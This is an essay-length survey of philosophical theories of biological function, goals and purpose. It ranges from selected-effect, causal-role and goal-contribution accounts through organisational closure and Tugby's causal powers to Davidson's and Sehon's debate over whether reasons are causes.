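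Millikan accepts the result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has misled many people who knew what "gold" means. Nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever existed without a history of selection, so in the real world a heart's structure is a reliable sign that it has a function. The structure does not give the heart its function, however, just as turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid but does not make something an acid.

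The comparison with gold is not quite right, because a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by how their atomic structures make them behave, but no surgeon could tell the double's heart from the original. The two hearts have the same present structure, and that structure explains everything either one does. History explains why people have hearts at all, but it can't explain why the double has one. Millikan's verdict is therefore reasonable if functions are meant to explain why parts exist, but it is much harder to accept for behaviour. When the double walks to the tap and fills a glass, it seems to be seeking water as plainly as anyone else. On Garson's theory, the double would acquire some functions as it learned and its brain kept some connections and lost others, but it would not yet have them on its first trip to the tap.

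As the example shows, two hearts can match molecule for molecule and still differ in function, so the function depends on something outside the heart as it is now. Tugby calls selected functions "somewhat contingent and extrinsic" for this reason. But no designer assigned the function and no observer's model creates it, and Garson insists that such functions exist whatever anyone thinks or values. Pumping is therefore an intrinsic purpose of the heart in the usual sense. It is extrinsic only because it comes from the heart's ancestors and the conditions in which they lived, whereas McShea and Babcock's fields have to be present now.

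### What a part contributes now

Cummins thinks a function can explain why something is there only if somebody put it there. A sundial's maker included a pointer because they believed it would cast a useful shadow, so the pointer's function explains why it is there. Nobody put hearts in animals, so on his view the heart's function can't explain why animals have hearts. Biologists do infer that an organism has a certain part from what the organism does, as when they conclude from photosynthesis that a plant contains chlorophyll. But they can draw this conclusion only because chlorophyll explains the plant's ability to photosynthesize.

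For Cummins, then, functions belong to a particular way of explaining abilities, which is to break a complicated ability down into simpler ones. An assembly line can produce cars because each worker can do one task and the tasks follow in the right order. A worker may also be able to sing, but her function on the line is whatever we cite to explain how the line makes cars. In general, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis of the system's ability to do *G*, if

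- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*, and
- the analysis appropriately and adequately explains how *s* can do *G*, partly by citing this capability of *x*.

Let *s* be the circulatory system, and let *G* be delivering oxygen to the tissues. A resting adult's heart beats about 70 times a minute and pumps about 70 millilitres of blood per beat, or nearly 5 litres a minute. Blood leaving the lungs carries about 200 millilitres of oxygen per litre, so the system delivers roughly a litre of oxygen a minute. We explain this delivery by the heart's capacity to pump, the lungs' capacity to load the blood with oxygen and the arteries' capacity to carry it, so pumping, loading and carrying are the functions of these organs. The sound of the heart plays no part in the explanation. A physiologist can explain the pumping in the same way, by the chambers that contract and the valves that stop blood flowing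 back, and so on down to processes that chemistry explains directly.

Because this account doesn't depend on history, it gives the double's heart the function of pumping and the man's mutant organ the function of fighting viruses. Cummins adds that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because they had plenty of food and no predators, biologists would still say that their wings were for flying. The account also suits palaeontologists, who can seldom discover what selection favoured in an extinct animal but can often work out from a fossil what its bones enabled it to do. Amundson and Lauder defend the account partly for this reason.

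### Too many functions

The most common complaint about causal-role accounts is that they assign functions to too many things. Clouds, for example, would have the function of producing rain, because this helps explain how the water cycle keeps soil moist enough for plants. Millikan agrees that clouds *function as* rain producers in that cycle, but she says they have no purpose.

Cummins tests his account on a more trivial example. Every part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and together the parts produce a "circulatory noise". The heartbeat explains why this noise throbs and why its tempo varies. If this counts as an analysis, then making a throbbing sound is a function of the heart after all. Cummins answers that an analysis is more valuable when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's, when they are of a different kind, and when the organisation of the parts explains more.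 Delivering oxygen meets all three criteria well, since no single part can do it and the parts have to work together. The circulatory noise is only the sum of the parts' noises. Cummins concedes that the difference is one of degree, which he calls "philosophically disappointing".

This deals with the thump fairly well, but not with cancer. A tumour's ability to grow and spread is complicated, and researchers explain it by what particular genes and cells contribute. By Cummins's standards this is an excellent analysis, and it gives those genes the function of helping the tumour to spread. Some philosophers count this as an advantage, since medical researchers need to analyse diseases. Others think it shows that we cannot tell what a part is for from its causal role alone.

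A defender can reply that the question under investigation determines the system, so the choice is not arbitrary. A doctor who asks how the body delivers oxygen has to look at the circulatory system, and it is then a matter of fact whether the heart contributes by pumping or by making a sound. If she asks instead how doctors detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope, the relevant system includes the doctor, and the sound has a role. For an oncologist, the system is the tumour. This reply shows that people cannot simply make up functions, but it doesn't show that oxygen delivery is the right thing to ask about.

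Causal-role functions are therefore partly extrinsic, in the sense that concerns observers. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter object that hearts would have had their functions even if no people had existed to take an interest in them. Cummins can agree that hearts would still have pumped and so delivered oxygen, but on his account there would have been no reason to call pumping *the* function of the heart and thumping a side effect. Likewise, he can say what the thermostat's sensor contributes to keeping a room at 20 degrees, but the sensor also contributes to the electricity bill, and his account gives no reason to favour one contribution over the other.

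Many philosophers now accept both accounts as answers to different questions. A biologist explains why zebras have stripes by citing what stripes did for earlier zebras, but explains how a body delivers oxygen by citing what the heart does now. Millikan and Garson both allow this second use of "function". The compromise works well for biology, but it implies that the double's heart has a causal role and no purpose.

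### Functions that depend on goals

Boorse would give that heart a purpose. He starts from a problem Cummins noticed. If a part's function is to help the whole perform *its* function, then the heart's function depends on the circulatory system's, which depends on the animal's, and an animal doesn't seem to have one. Cummins ends the regress at whatever ability somebody wants to explain, while Boorse ends it at a goal. In his 1976 definition, a part performs the function *Z* at a given time if it is doing *Z* then and thereby causally contributing to a goal of the system it serves.

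According to Boorse, an animal's goals are to survive and reproduce. The heart's pumping contributes to these goals, and a tumour's growth works against them. Clouds have no function unless the water cycle has a goal. The double's heart has the function of pumping from its first beat if the double has the goal of staying alive.

Boorse distinguishes performing a function from having one. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs the function of protecting a soldier, but such books don't have that function, because they don't do this regularly. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, a more recent defence of the approach, likewise requires a part to make its contribution regularly, reliably and at an appropriate rate.

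Regular luck remains a difficulty for accounts that define functions by survival and reproduction, and Schwartz lists several awkward cases. A flying fish would die if its weight didn't bring it back to the water, but weight hardly seems to be *for* that. The sound of the heart alerts doctors to dangerous illnesses, and if doctors save enough lives by listening to hearts, thumping becomes a function of the heart on Boorse's theory. Boorse accepts this kind of result, saying that if most people came to wear glasses, holding them up would be a new function of the nose. Neander thinks this is plainly wrong, and the selected-effect account does handle these cases better.

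Tugby nevertheless prefers Boorse's approach to the other two, arguing that selection is too narrow to be the source of all functions, because some useful traits have no history of selection, and that causal role is too broad, because nearly everything has some causal role. Contribution to a goal avoids both faults, and it can still explain why a trait is there when past contributions to survival caused the trait to spread. Tugby concludes that functions ultimately depend on goals, so understanding functions requires a theory of goals.

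The argument succeeds against Cummins if we want to distinguish what a part is for from what it merely does. It is less successful against Millikan. Tugby redescribes selected functions as past contributions to a goal, the survival of the genes responsible. But genes for hearts spread whenever animals with hearts leave more offspring, whether or not anyone treats offspring as a goal. Selection can even favour a trait that kills its bearer, as with salmon that die after spawning. Selected-effect functions can therefore exist without goals. The functions that do seem to need goals are those with no history of selection, such as the functions of the double's heart and the first mutant organ.

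Boorse's theory of functions depends on a theory of goals and shares that theory's problems. Tugby suggests that Boorse left the account of goals to Nagel and the cyberneticists, but a marble in a bowl can pass their tests for having a goal. If the marble's goal is to reach the bottom, then its roundness has the function of helping it to roll there. The theory also allows one activity to serve several systems. When a bird eats an insect, it contributes to its own survival, the survival of its species and perhaps the balance of the insect population. Boorse accepts a function relative to each of these systems that really has a goal. Whether his functions are extrinsic therefore depends on where the goals come from, and if an animal's goal exists only in an observer's model, the purpose of its heart exists only there too.

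A theory of functions cannot replace a theory of goals either. If a biologist knew only that selection had favoured the movements of Wright's plankton because they helped the plankton escape predators, the biologist could not predict that the plankton would follow a lamp.

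## Purposes that arise from self-maintaining organisation

If the functions of hearts and kidneys depend on the animal's goals, something must give it those goals. One candidate is the animal's own activity. A living body constantly breaks down and rebuilds itself, and some philosophers hold that its basic goal is to keep rebuilding itself. Such a goal would not depend on a designer or an observer's model. It also would not depend on the animal's ancestors, as a selected-effect function does.

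### Kant's natural purposes

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, retell his example of a traveller on an apparently deserted island who finds a regular hexagon in the sand and concludes that a person drew it. For Kant, the hexagon is a purpose because somebody's concept of it came first and guided the drawing. Organisms are at least as orderly, but a tree, unlike a drawing, also produces other trees, produces itself by growing, and has parts that keep one another alive, as leaves feed the branches that hold them up.

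Kant called such a thing a "natural purpose" and set two conditions for it:

- Each part can exist, and have the form it has, only through its relation to the whole. This is true of clocks too, since a clockmaker shapes each wheel to fit a plan.
- The parts produce one another and so form a whole, without anybody's plan. Clocks fail this condition because they don't make other clocks or replace their own broken wheels.

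Kant did not think anyone could show that nature really contains such purposes. He recognised only two kinds of cause, mechanical causes and the intentions of rational beings. Mechanical causes seemed to him unable to account for a tree, and citing an intention would bring God into natural science. He concluded that biologists must study organisms as if someone had designed them, but that this way of thinking guides their research without explaining anything. He thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered.

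Many philosophers of biology reply that Darwin was that Newton. They keep Kant's advice as a heuristic, since asking what a part is for helps biologists find mechanisms, but they use natural selection to explain why organisms look designed. On a rival reading, which began with the German idealists Schelling and Hegel, the parts of an organism really do produce one another, and Kant noticed this but could not fit it into his system. Gambarotto and Nahas think that both readings depart from Kant, and they want biologists to take the rival one more seriously. They argue that natural selection removes the need for a designer, but that Kant's idea was about more than design.

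Kant's pessimism rests largely on his assumption that a purpose requires an intention. Anyone who drops that assumption still has to explain, in ordinary causal terms, how parts produce one another and why this should count as having a purpose.

### From autopoiesis to closure

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the living cell as "autopoietic", or self-producing. A cell is a network of processes that continually produces its own components, including the membrane that encloses it. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that Maturana and Varela at first called living systems purposeless machines and held that purposes belong to an observer's description, but that Varela later changed his mind. A paper he wrote with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, attributes intrinsic teleology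 to life.

Circular production alone is too common to distinguish living things. In the Earth's water cycle, clouds turn into rain, rain feeds rivers and lakes, and evaporation forms new clouds. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that this cycle has no purpose because it does not produce the things that direct it, such as the slope of the ground, which determines where the water runs. Rivers dig their own beds, but the water would still circulate if they did not.

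Mossio and Bich therefore distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a flow or transformation of matter and energy, such as a chemical reaction. A constraint channels a process and stays the same while doing so, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale. Skin holds water in the body from hour to hour and so acts as a constraint, although the body replaces the skin's material over about a month.

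Two imaginary enzymes, E₁ and E₂, show the simplest way in which constraints can depend on each other:

E₁ turns X into E₂

E₂ turns Y into E₁

X and Y are raw materials from outside. Both enzymes break down after a while, so the supply of each enzyme lasts only as long as the other keeps making more. If somebody removes half of the E₂, E₁ will replace it. If a poison permanently disables all the E₂, the remaining E₁ breaks down, nothing replaces it, and production stops.

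In organisational closure, constraints depend on one another and help to maintain one another (Montévil and Mossio, 2015). In a human body, the heart channels the flow of blood, which carries oxygen to the diaphragm. The diaphragm draws air into the lungs, and oxygen from that air keeps the heart muscle alive. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who introduced the term "organisational closure", stressed that organisms are still open to matter and energy. Food and air come from outside, but the body makes and maintains the organs that use them.

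### Functions and norms

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, build a theory of functions on closure. On their account, a trait has a function in a system if and only if:

1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
2. that organisation produces and maintains the trait; and
3. the system is differentiated, meaning that it produces several distinct structures, each of which contributes to its maintenance in a different way.

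A heart meets all three conditions by pumping blood. Oxygen helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't produce it, so oxygen is useful without having a function. A tumour lives off the body and does nothing to maintain it, so its growth has no function in the body, however well researchers can analyse that growth.

A candle flame maintains the conditions for its own burning. Its heat vaporises the wax, keeps the gas hot enough to burn, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues counted this as a simple form of closure, and allowed that the burning can be explained partly by its effects. But they denied that the flame's parts have functions, because all its ingredients combine into a single pattern in which their contributions can't be told apart. By 2014 Mossio and Bich had narrowed closure to a network of constraints that depend on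 one another. They left open whether flames and whirlpools have purposes of some simpler kind.

The circle of dependence is also supposed to supply a norm. If a heart stops pumping, the body dies and the heart dies with it. Mossio and colleagues conclude that the system "must" work in a certain way or cease to exist, so the conditions of its existence are the standard for its activity. A diseased heart malfunctions because the body still maintains it, but it no longer contributes enough to maintaining the body.

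This account handles the marble in the bowl better than Nagel's criteria did. A marble's rolling does not help keep the marble or the bowl in existence, and a thermostat does not maintain itself by keeping a room at 20 degrees. But kidneys would soon die if the blood's water content strayed too far from 90 per cent, so their survival depends on the level they regulate.

The account also gives Wright's formula a clear meaning without appealing to ancestors. Today's heart is there because it pumped yesterday. The heart of Millikan's accidental double has a function as soon as the heart and the body maintain each other, even if the double has no descendants. Yesterday's pumping explains why a heart is still there, but it can't explain why an embryo formed a heart before the first beat. Past selection can help to explain that.

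Many functions are not necessary for survival. People who lose their sight survive, but they have to find new ways of moving around and getting food. Mossio and colleagues therefore tie each function to a "regime of self-maintenance", a particular way in which a system keeps itself going. Eyes have a function in the regime that relies on sight. By the same reasoning, holding up glasses can be a secondary function of the nose, much as Boorse allowed. Mossio and colleagues concede that which regime counts as basic depends on the context in which one defines the class of systems. Their account therefore depends partly on an observer's choice, though much less than Cummins's does.

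### Deacon's teleodynamics

Deacon thinks that purpose does not begin in flames and whirlpools. As García-Valdecasas explains, such systems become orderly by using up what drives them as fast as possible, so a flame hastens its own end. Deacon therefore has to explain how living things could arise from processes that destroy the conditions they depend on.

His answer is "teleodynamics", which begins when two self-organising processes are linked so that each supplies what the other needs and stops it from running to exhaustion. He models this with the autogen, the hypothetical chemical system whose shell halts the reaction that built it. If the shell breaks and the pieces scatter among fresh raw materials, more than one autogen may form, so the system can reproduce and perhaps evolve.

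The two enzymes maintain each other, but nothing prevents them from using up their raw materials and disappearing. Deacon's account adds a way to prevent this, because the autogen stops consuming materials before they run out. But the autogen is still a very simple system that would need only chemistry to work, so the question of why its survival should count as a *goal* arises again.

### From metabolism to behaviour

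The goal of staying alive is too general to distinguish looking for ginger ale from looking for iced tea. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) extend the organisational account to behaviour, starting with habits. Each performance of a habit strengthens the connections in the brain and the muscles that support it, much as water deepens a riverbed, which then channels more water. A single self-maintaining habit is more like a parasite than a person. But when many habits depend on one another, they form a web that can hold together or fall apart as a whole. Barandiaran and Rama argue that this gives behaviour its own norms, which the body's metabolism supports but does not determine.

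Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a second-order constraint, a temporary condition that shapes which habits become active. They borrow the idea of an attractor, a state towards which a system tends, but argue that a goal is more than an attractor. If every attractor were a goal, an animal could never fail, because whatever state it ended in would have been its goal, and its ultimate goal would be to die. A goal also stops attracting the animal once it is achieved, whereas the bottom of a bowl keeps attracting a marble that has reached it. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket that changes shape as the ball moves, and identify the agent with the whole system that keeps reshaping the ball's path rather than with the ball itself.

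Goals also serve other goals. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass, partly to feel at ease. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, so the guest tries a shop and then a café. If every source failed, the guest would have to find some other way to feel at ease. From such cases Barandiaran and Rama derive minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

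- It begins in relation to a goal.
- While it is under way, the agent can compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
- It ends in a way that is sensitive to the goal. The agent succeeds and moves on, or fails and then tries again, adjusts or gives up. Blind repetition does not qualify.

These requirements allow for Perry's missing pin, since a person can search for a pin, try another room and give up even if there is no pin. Likewise, a migrating bird can head for a breeding ground that a change in climate has made useless. Barandiaran and Rama also apply their account to a mistake Piaget observed in infants. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant will look there again even after watching somebody hide it elsewhere. On their view, the infant really is after the toy, but fails to coordinate its goals and habits.

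The account is weakest in its highest goal, which is to maintain the whole web of habits. A dead body has plainly failed to maintain itself, but people can lose many of their habits, gain new ones and carry on. It is much harder to say when a web of habits has ceased to exist, so the norm is vaguer than the one for metabolism.

### Is self-maintenance enough for an end?

García-Valdecasas tests the idea of autopoiesis against autocatalysis, in which chemicals speed up one another's production. Molecule A catalyses the production of B, B catalyses the production of C, and C catalyses the production of A. This set produces and regenerates itself, yet he thinks it has no purpose. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets because they depend on a container they have not made, whereas a cell makes its own membrane. García-Valdecasas finds the exclusion rather arbitrary, since Varela also said that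 life depends on the organisation of processes and not on particular materials.

The example is just as awkward for closure of constraints, because A, B and C are arranged much like the two imaginary enzymes. Mossio and Bich give a system that makes all its own catalysts as a minimal case of one form of closure. They say they know of no clear non-living example outside theoretical models, and that any real one would need chemistry so complicated that it would be on the edge of biology. They are therefore willing to grant it a purpose. Their position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who is sure that three kinds of molecule in a flask aren't aiming at anything.

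García-Valdecasas's deeper objection is that something can stay in existence without having an end. Like Bedau, he thinks an end must benefit something. He finds nothing that benefits here, because each new A molecule is a different molecule from the old ones and "the set" is only an abstraction. He also distinguishes a necessary condition from a purpose, since hearts are necessary for heart attacks but that is not their purpose.

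The heart attack is a poor counterexample to Mossio and colleagues' account, because it does nothing to maintain the body that maintains the heart. The general objection is still a good one. An animal will die unless its heart pumps, and a flame will go out unless it vaporises wax, but neither fact shows that survival is a goal. To conclude that a system ought to do something because it would otherwise cease to exist, one has to assume that its existence matters, at least to the system.

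García-Valdecasas believes that teleodynamics fills this gap. He argues that when two processes restrain each other, a further constraint arises that governs both and has the goal of keeping the whole together, which makes the whole an individual that can benefit. Nahas and Sachs replied in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* (*Synthese*, 2023) that a constraint on constraints would presumably consist of interlocking constraints, which the organisational account already has. They trace the remaining disagreement to what each side wants from a theory. García-Valdecasas wants something like Aristotle's view, on which an organism has a good of its own, and this could help philosophers who want to find a place for values in nature. A biologist modelling the control of blood sugar doesn't need that view, and it isn't a problem for the biologist if the same model also fits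 a candle flame.

*Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* gives a similar reply to Garson's objection that closure applies to many simple, non-living systems. It treats closure as an effort to build models that emphasise generality, which is a virtue in a model even if it would be a fault in a definition of life.

This may settle the matter for biologists, but not for anyone asking whether organisms really have ends. If closure is only a useful model, the goals we identify with it belong to an observer's description and are extrinsic. Nahas and Sachs discuss a related worry, that what counts as a constraint may vary with the researcher's interests. Someone could describe the pool of molten wax and the rising column of hot gas as separate structures that help maintain each other, and the flame would then seem to have parts with functions. A purpose is intrinsic only if it arises from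 a circle of constraints that exists however anyone describes it.

Nahas and Sachs are nevertheless right to doubt that García-Valdecasas's further constraint can explain goal-directedness. If persistence doesn't make a cell the beneficiary of its own activity, it is hard to see why adding a constraint that restrains the activity should make an autogen a beneficiary. To say that the governing constraint has the goal of preserving the whole assumes what the theory was meant to explain.

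### Sacrifice, reproduction and change

Not everything organisms do helps to maintain them. Salmon wear themselves out to spawn, and a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Activities that kill the individual, or at least do nothing to preserve it, are a problem for the organisational account. Sterility alone doesn't raise this problem, since a mule's heart keeps the mule alive whether or not the mule can breed.

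Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function relative to the individual. They suggest that individuals belong to larger self-maintaining systems, such as a lineage or an ecosystem, which individuals help to maintain and which produce and maintain individuals in turn. They admitted in 2009 that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno returned to the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011).

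The reply works for the honeybee, whose colony feeds its workers and depends on them for its defence. It is less convincing for a person who runs into a burning house to save a stranger. No larger system obviously depends on the rescue, and even if one did, the rescuer's goal is to save the stranger, not to maintain that system. Barandiaran and Rama could say that the act expresses the rescuer's identity, but if she dies, her web of habits ends too, so the act has not maintained it.

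Metamorphosis raises the question of what self-maintenance preserves, since a tadpole that only maintained itself as it was would keep its gills and tail. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, which compares Kant with the organisational account, newer versions of the account address this by adding regulatory constraints, which detect changes and switch the body from one way of maintaining itself to another. On this view, an unbroken causal process continues from tadpole to frog, linking one self-maintaining organisation to the next, although the parts and their functions change. Each stage has its own goal of staying viable, and the tadpole does not aim to become a frog.

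This answers the objection, but it gives up Aristotle's idea that growth is *towards* the mature form. If each stage aims only at its own viability, something else, such as the selection of the genes involved, must explain why development regularly ends in an adult frog.

### Why artefacts fail the condition

Mossio and Bich hold that artefacts have only extrinsic purposes. A knife's purpose is to cut, which blunts the knife instead of maintaining it. Its maker or user sets that purpose, and people make and sharpen it. The parts of a computer survive when somebody takes the machine apart, but an animal's organs soon die outside the body unless somebody preserves them. Even a machine that regulates itself has no intrinsic purpose if its regulation serves only a target that a person chose.

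The argument works for knives and thermostats, but it doesn't show that everything people make must lack purposes of its own. Whether a thing has its own purposes depends on whether its activity maintains it, not on who made it. A synthetic cell that rebuilt its own parts would qualify, and an AI system would have to meet the same condition.

A knife's usefulness also keeps it in existence, in a sense, because people look after knives that cut well. A cook and her knife can be treated as one system, in which the knife helps to feed the cook and the cook keeps the knife sharp, much as a bird repairs the nest that shelters it. Mossio and colleagues expected their account to extend to the functions of artefacts, though they left the details for later. If it does, cutting is a function of the knife in the same way that pumping is a function of the heart. Even then, the knife serves the cook's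 goal without having one of its own.

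## Ends as irreducible: causal powers and reasons for action

Most accounts of goals and functions explain ends in terms of something else, such as self-correcting behaviour, past selection or a body that maintains itself. Some philosophers think that every such explanation must leave something out, because directedness towards an end is a basic feature of the world. They argue for this in two separate debates, one in metaphysics about what makes salt soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and one in philosophy of mind about what makes it true that a person acted for one reason and not another.

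### The dog in the cave

Tugby, who holds that functions depend on goals, begins with unachieved goals. A dog shut in a cave paws at the door. It seems to be trying to get out, but nothing it does gets it outside. Tugby also describes his baby son, who sometimes cried at night while both parents slept through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and there ought to be a fact about which he wanted, but the crying alone doesn't determine it.

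Nagel could reply, as with Perry's missing pin, that the dog *would* have left if somebody had opened the door. But suppose it is freezing outside, and when the door opens the dog feels the cold and decides to stay. It was trying to leave, although it would not have left. Nagel could add the condition that the dog's goal doesn't change, but then his definition of a goal mentions goals. Saying that the dog would leave in ideal conditions doesn't help either, because only someone who knows what the dog is after can say which conditions are ideal.

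Tugby also asks what makes it true that the dog would leave. The obvious answer is that it wants to get out. If so, the goal explains what the dog would do, but Nagel's account requires the reverse.

Another reply is that the system contains a representation of its goal, as a thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees. Tugby objects that nothing in a thermostat literally represents anything to it, and that representing what doesn't exist seems to require a mind. This objection is weaker, because the dial setting gives the thermostat a target whether or not we call it a representation.

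### What a power is

A causal power is a property that consists, at least partly, in what the thing that has it can do. Fragility is a power to break when struck, and solubility is a power to dissolve. Philosophers call the breaking or dissolving the power's "manifestation". A wine glass that stays unbroken in a cabinet for two hundred years can be fragile the whole time.

The rival view, categoricalism, holds that properties do nothing by themselves and that separate laws of nature determine how things with those properties behave. Believers in powers reply that nothing could have salt's properties and fail to be soluble. Tugby adds that we learn about properties only through what things do, so it is hard to see how we could know anything about a property wholly distinct from any power.

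A glass packed in thick foam is fragile, even though it would not break if someone dropped it. It is a counterexample to defining a fragile thing as one that would break if dropped, a definition that avoids any talk of direction. Such counterexamples have persuaded some philosophers to treat powers as basic. In 2003 George Molnar proposed that a power is directed at its manifestation as a thought is directed at its object. Salt can be soluble without ever dissolving, just as people can think about unicorns though there are none. Tugby finds the comparison too loose, because a power produces its manifestation once something triggers it, whereas a belief about unicorns does nothing to bring one about.

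He prefers a theory that Nick Kroll published in 2017, which has three parts:

- To have a disposition to do *M* in condition *C* is to be in a state directed at the end that one does *M* when *C*.
- When *C* sets off the disposition, either *M* happens at once or a process directed at *M* begins.
- A process directed at an end would reach that end if it continued without interruption.

If a cook dropped a cube of salt into water and fished it out a second later, the process was still directed towards complete dissolution. Kroll does not define "directed" in simpler terms, and critics complain that the word is no clearer than the notion of a disposition, which it is supposed to explain.

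David Armstrong objected that an unused power seems to point to something that doesn't exist. Tugby answers that a cube of salt that stays dry for ever is directed at dissolving as a type of event, not at any particular episode of dissolving. He thinks that such types exist even if they never have any instances, which is a form of Platonism. This answers the objection only for people who accept such abstract types. Tugby acknowledges that other believers in powers reject Platonism and look for the missing manifestation among unrealised possibilities.

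### From powers to goals

In Tugby's theory, a system has a goal when its characteristic powers are plastic and persistent, and the goal is whatever those powers are directed at. A homing missile's goal is latent while the missile is in storage and becomes active at launch. If a decoy diverts the missile, the missile still had the power to destroy its target and had begun a process that would have destroyed it without the interference. Likewise, a bird that regularly fails to kill its prey can still have the power to do so, if it has the right anatomy and psychology.

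If salt is directed at dissolving, though, the theory seems to put purposes everywhere. Tugby accepts that all powers have ends, including those of an electron, but he denies that all of them have goals. Salt does not adjust its behaviour to make sure it dissolves, and a marble rolling across a floor will not return to its course if somebody pushes it aside.

This answer excludes the salt and the rolling marble, but a marble in a bowl does return. Tugby is inclined to count systems with only a little plasticity and persistence as goal-directed. His theory therefore separates goals from mere ends by the same tests that Nagel used, and faces the same equilibrium problem. He also suggests that goal-directed powers are the kind that feedback systems have. Requiring feedback could exclude the marble, but then feedback would distinguish the missile from the salt, since both have powers.

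Powers also don't settle which goal a system has as easily as Tugby suggests. A doctor's training enables her to heal people and to murder them. Tugby says a benevolent doctor has an immediate power only to heal, because she would have to change psychologically before she could murder anyone. But then we have to know what she wants before we can say which of her powers are immediate. The crying baby raises the same difficulty, since milk, play and a cuddle might all have soothed him.

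The directedness of a power does not supply a norm either. Salt has the power to dissolve, but salt that stays dry has not failed at anything, whereas a missile that misses its target has. Tugby suggests that a system should, in some sense, do what its characteristic powers are for. But solubility is characteristic of salt too, so something besides powers must explain why only the missile has failed.

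Impossible goals limit Tugby's account further. If someone tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, Tugby can say that the behaviour is directed at a type of event that exists but can have no instances in a world with our physics. He doubts that there are types whose instances would be logically impossible, so he has nothing similar to say about a mathematician trying to prove a false conjecture. He concedes that such cases may involve a different kind of goal-directedness, which depends on what the agent intends.

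### Reasons as causes

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a person's reasons explain her action without causing it. They argued that causes involve laws, which we discover by observing many similar cases, whereas we can usually tell why someone acted without knowing any laws. Davidson replied in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He agreed that explanations by reasons do not depend on laws in the way that explanations in natural science do, but held that they can still cite causes.

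According to Davidson, anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair of states the "primary reason" and claimed that it causes the action. He also thought that events related as cause and effect fall under a strict law, but that the law applies to them under their physical descriptions. We can explain what a person did without knowing that law.

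An example from *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) illustrates Davidson's best argument that reasons are causes. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. He knows that she likes lilies and that she appreciates being given flowers of any kind, but he acts on only one of these facts. Each would justify the purchase equally well, so the justification can't show which was his reason. Davidson's answer is that Ashwin's reason is the one that caused him to buy the lilies. He challenges anyone who denies that reasons are causes to find another answer.

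### The climber

Ten years later Davidson described a case that shows his own answer is incomplete. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. Brewer observes that the climber has a reason for letting go but doesn't let go for that reason.

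Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that a reason must cause an action in the right way, but he doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. In the introduction to his collected essays, he admits that this contradicts a footnote in his 1963 paper, where he had looked forward to a full set of sufficient conditions for intentional action. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, argues that the causal theory is circular if the only way to tell whether a chain is deviant is to check whether the action was intentional.

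One promising repair is to consider how the movement would have varied if the situation had been different. If the only way to drop the partner had been to undo a buckle, a climber who meant to drop him would have undone it, whereas the nervous climber's hands would only have shaken. In an intentional action, the desire and belief keep guiding the movement and fit it to the circumstances. This guidance is much like plasticity, and a causalist can describe it as a feature of the causal process.

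Stout also thinks that a better account of causal processes could solve the problem of deviance. His main objection to the causal theory is that it explains purposes by beliefs and intentions. He thinks we can attribute beliefs and intentions only to something whose activity we already understand as purposeful. If Boris returns a jacket because he can't afford it, the explanation cites a fact about his money. Stout denies that this is shorthand for a fact about his thoughts. He proposes that an action comes from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever it would be rational to do. On this view, explanation by ends is more basic than explanation by mental states, but it is still causal.

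### Purposes without causes

Scott Sehon, in *Teleological Realism* (2005), answers Davidson by separating purposes from causes altogether. If Joan goes to the kitchen to get a glass of wine, Sehon says, her purpose tells us what she was directing her behaviour towards and not what brought it about. Events in her brain and nerves did that. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, sets out the two principles on which Sehon's explanations rest:

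- Agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, given their circumstances, what they know and what they think.
- Agents have goals that are of value, given the same things.

As in Dennett's intentional stance, we look for the account that makes the most rational sense of what somebody does. Sehon applies this method to far fewer things than Dennett does. He thinks a cat's behaviour is rich enough for us to say that being fed or let outside has value from the cat's point of view. But a heat-seeking missile, a plant turning towards the sun and even a wasp only appear to have purposes, because causes can explain everything they do.

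Sehon answers the challenge about reasons by asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Ashwin also wanted to impress the florist. To find out which goal he was pursuing, we ask whether he would still have bought the lilies if they would have impressed the florist but upset Sarah. Sehon holds that such facts depend on the agent's purposes and not on causes.

Stoutland thinks this is a causal theory under another name. If Joan would not have gone to the kitchen without the goal of getting wine, then the goal helped to produce her going. This argument is slightly hasty, because not all dependence of this sort is causal. A woman would not be a widow if her husband had not died, but his death *makes* her a widow without setting off a process that ends in widowhood. Joan's goal and her walk to the kitchen are related differently, since she could have had the goal and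 stayed in her chair. Sehon also faces the question Tugby put to Nagel about what makes it true that she would have acted differently. He answers that her purpose does, and he treats that purpose as basic. He admits that, other things being equal, a theory that derived his two principles from physical science would be better.

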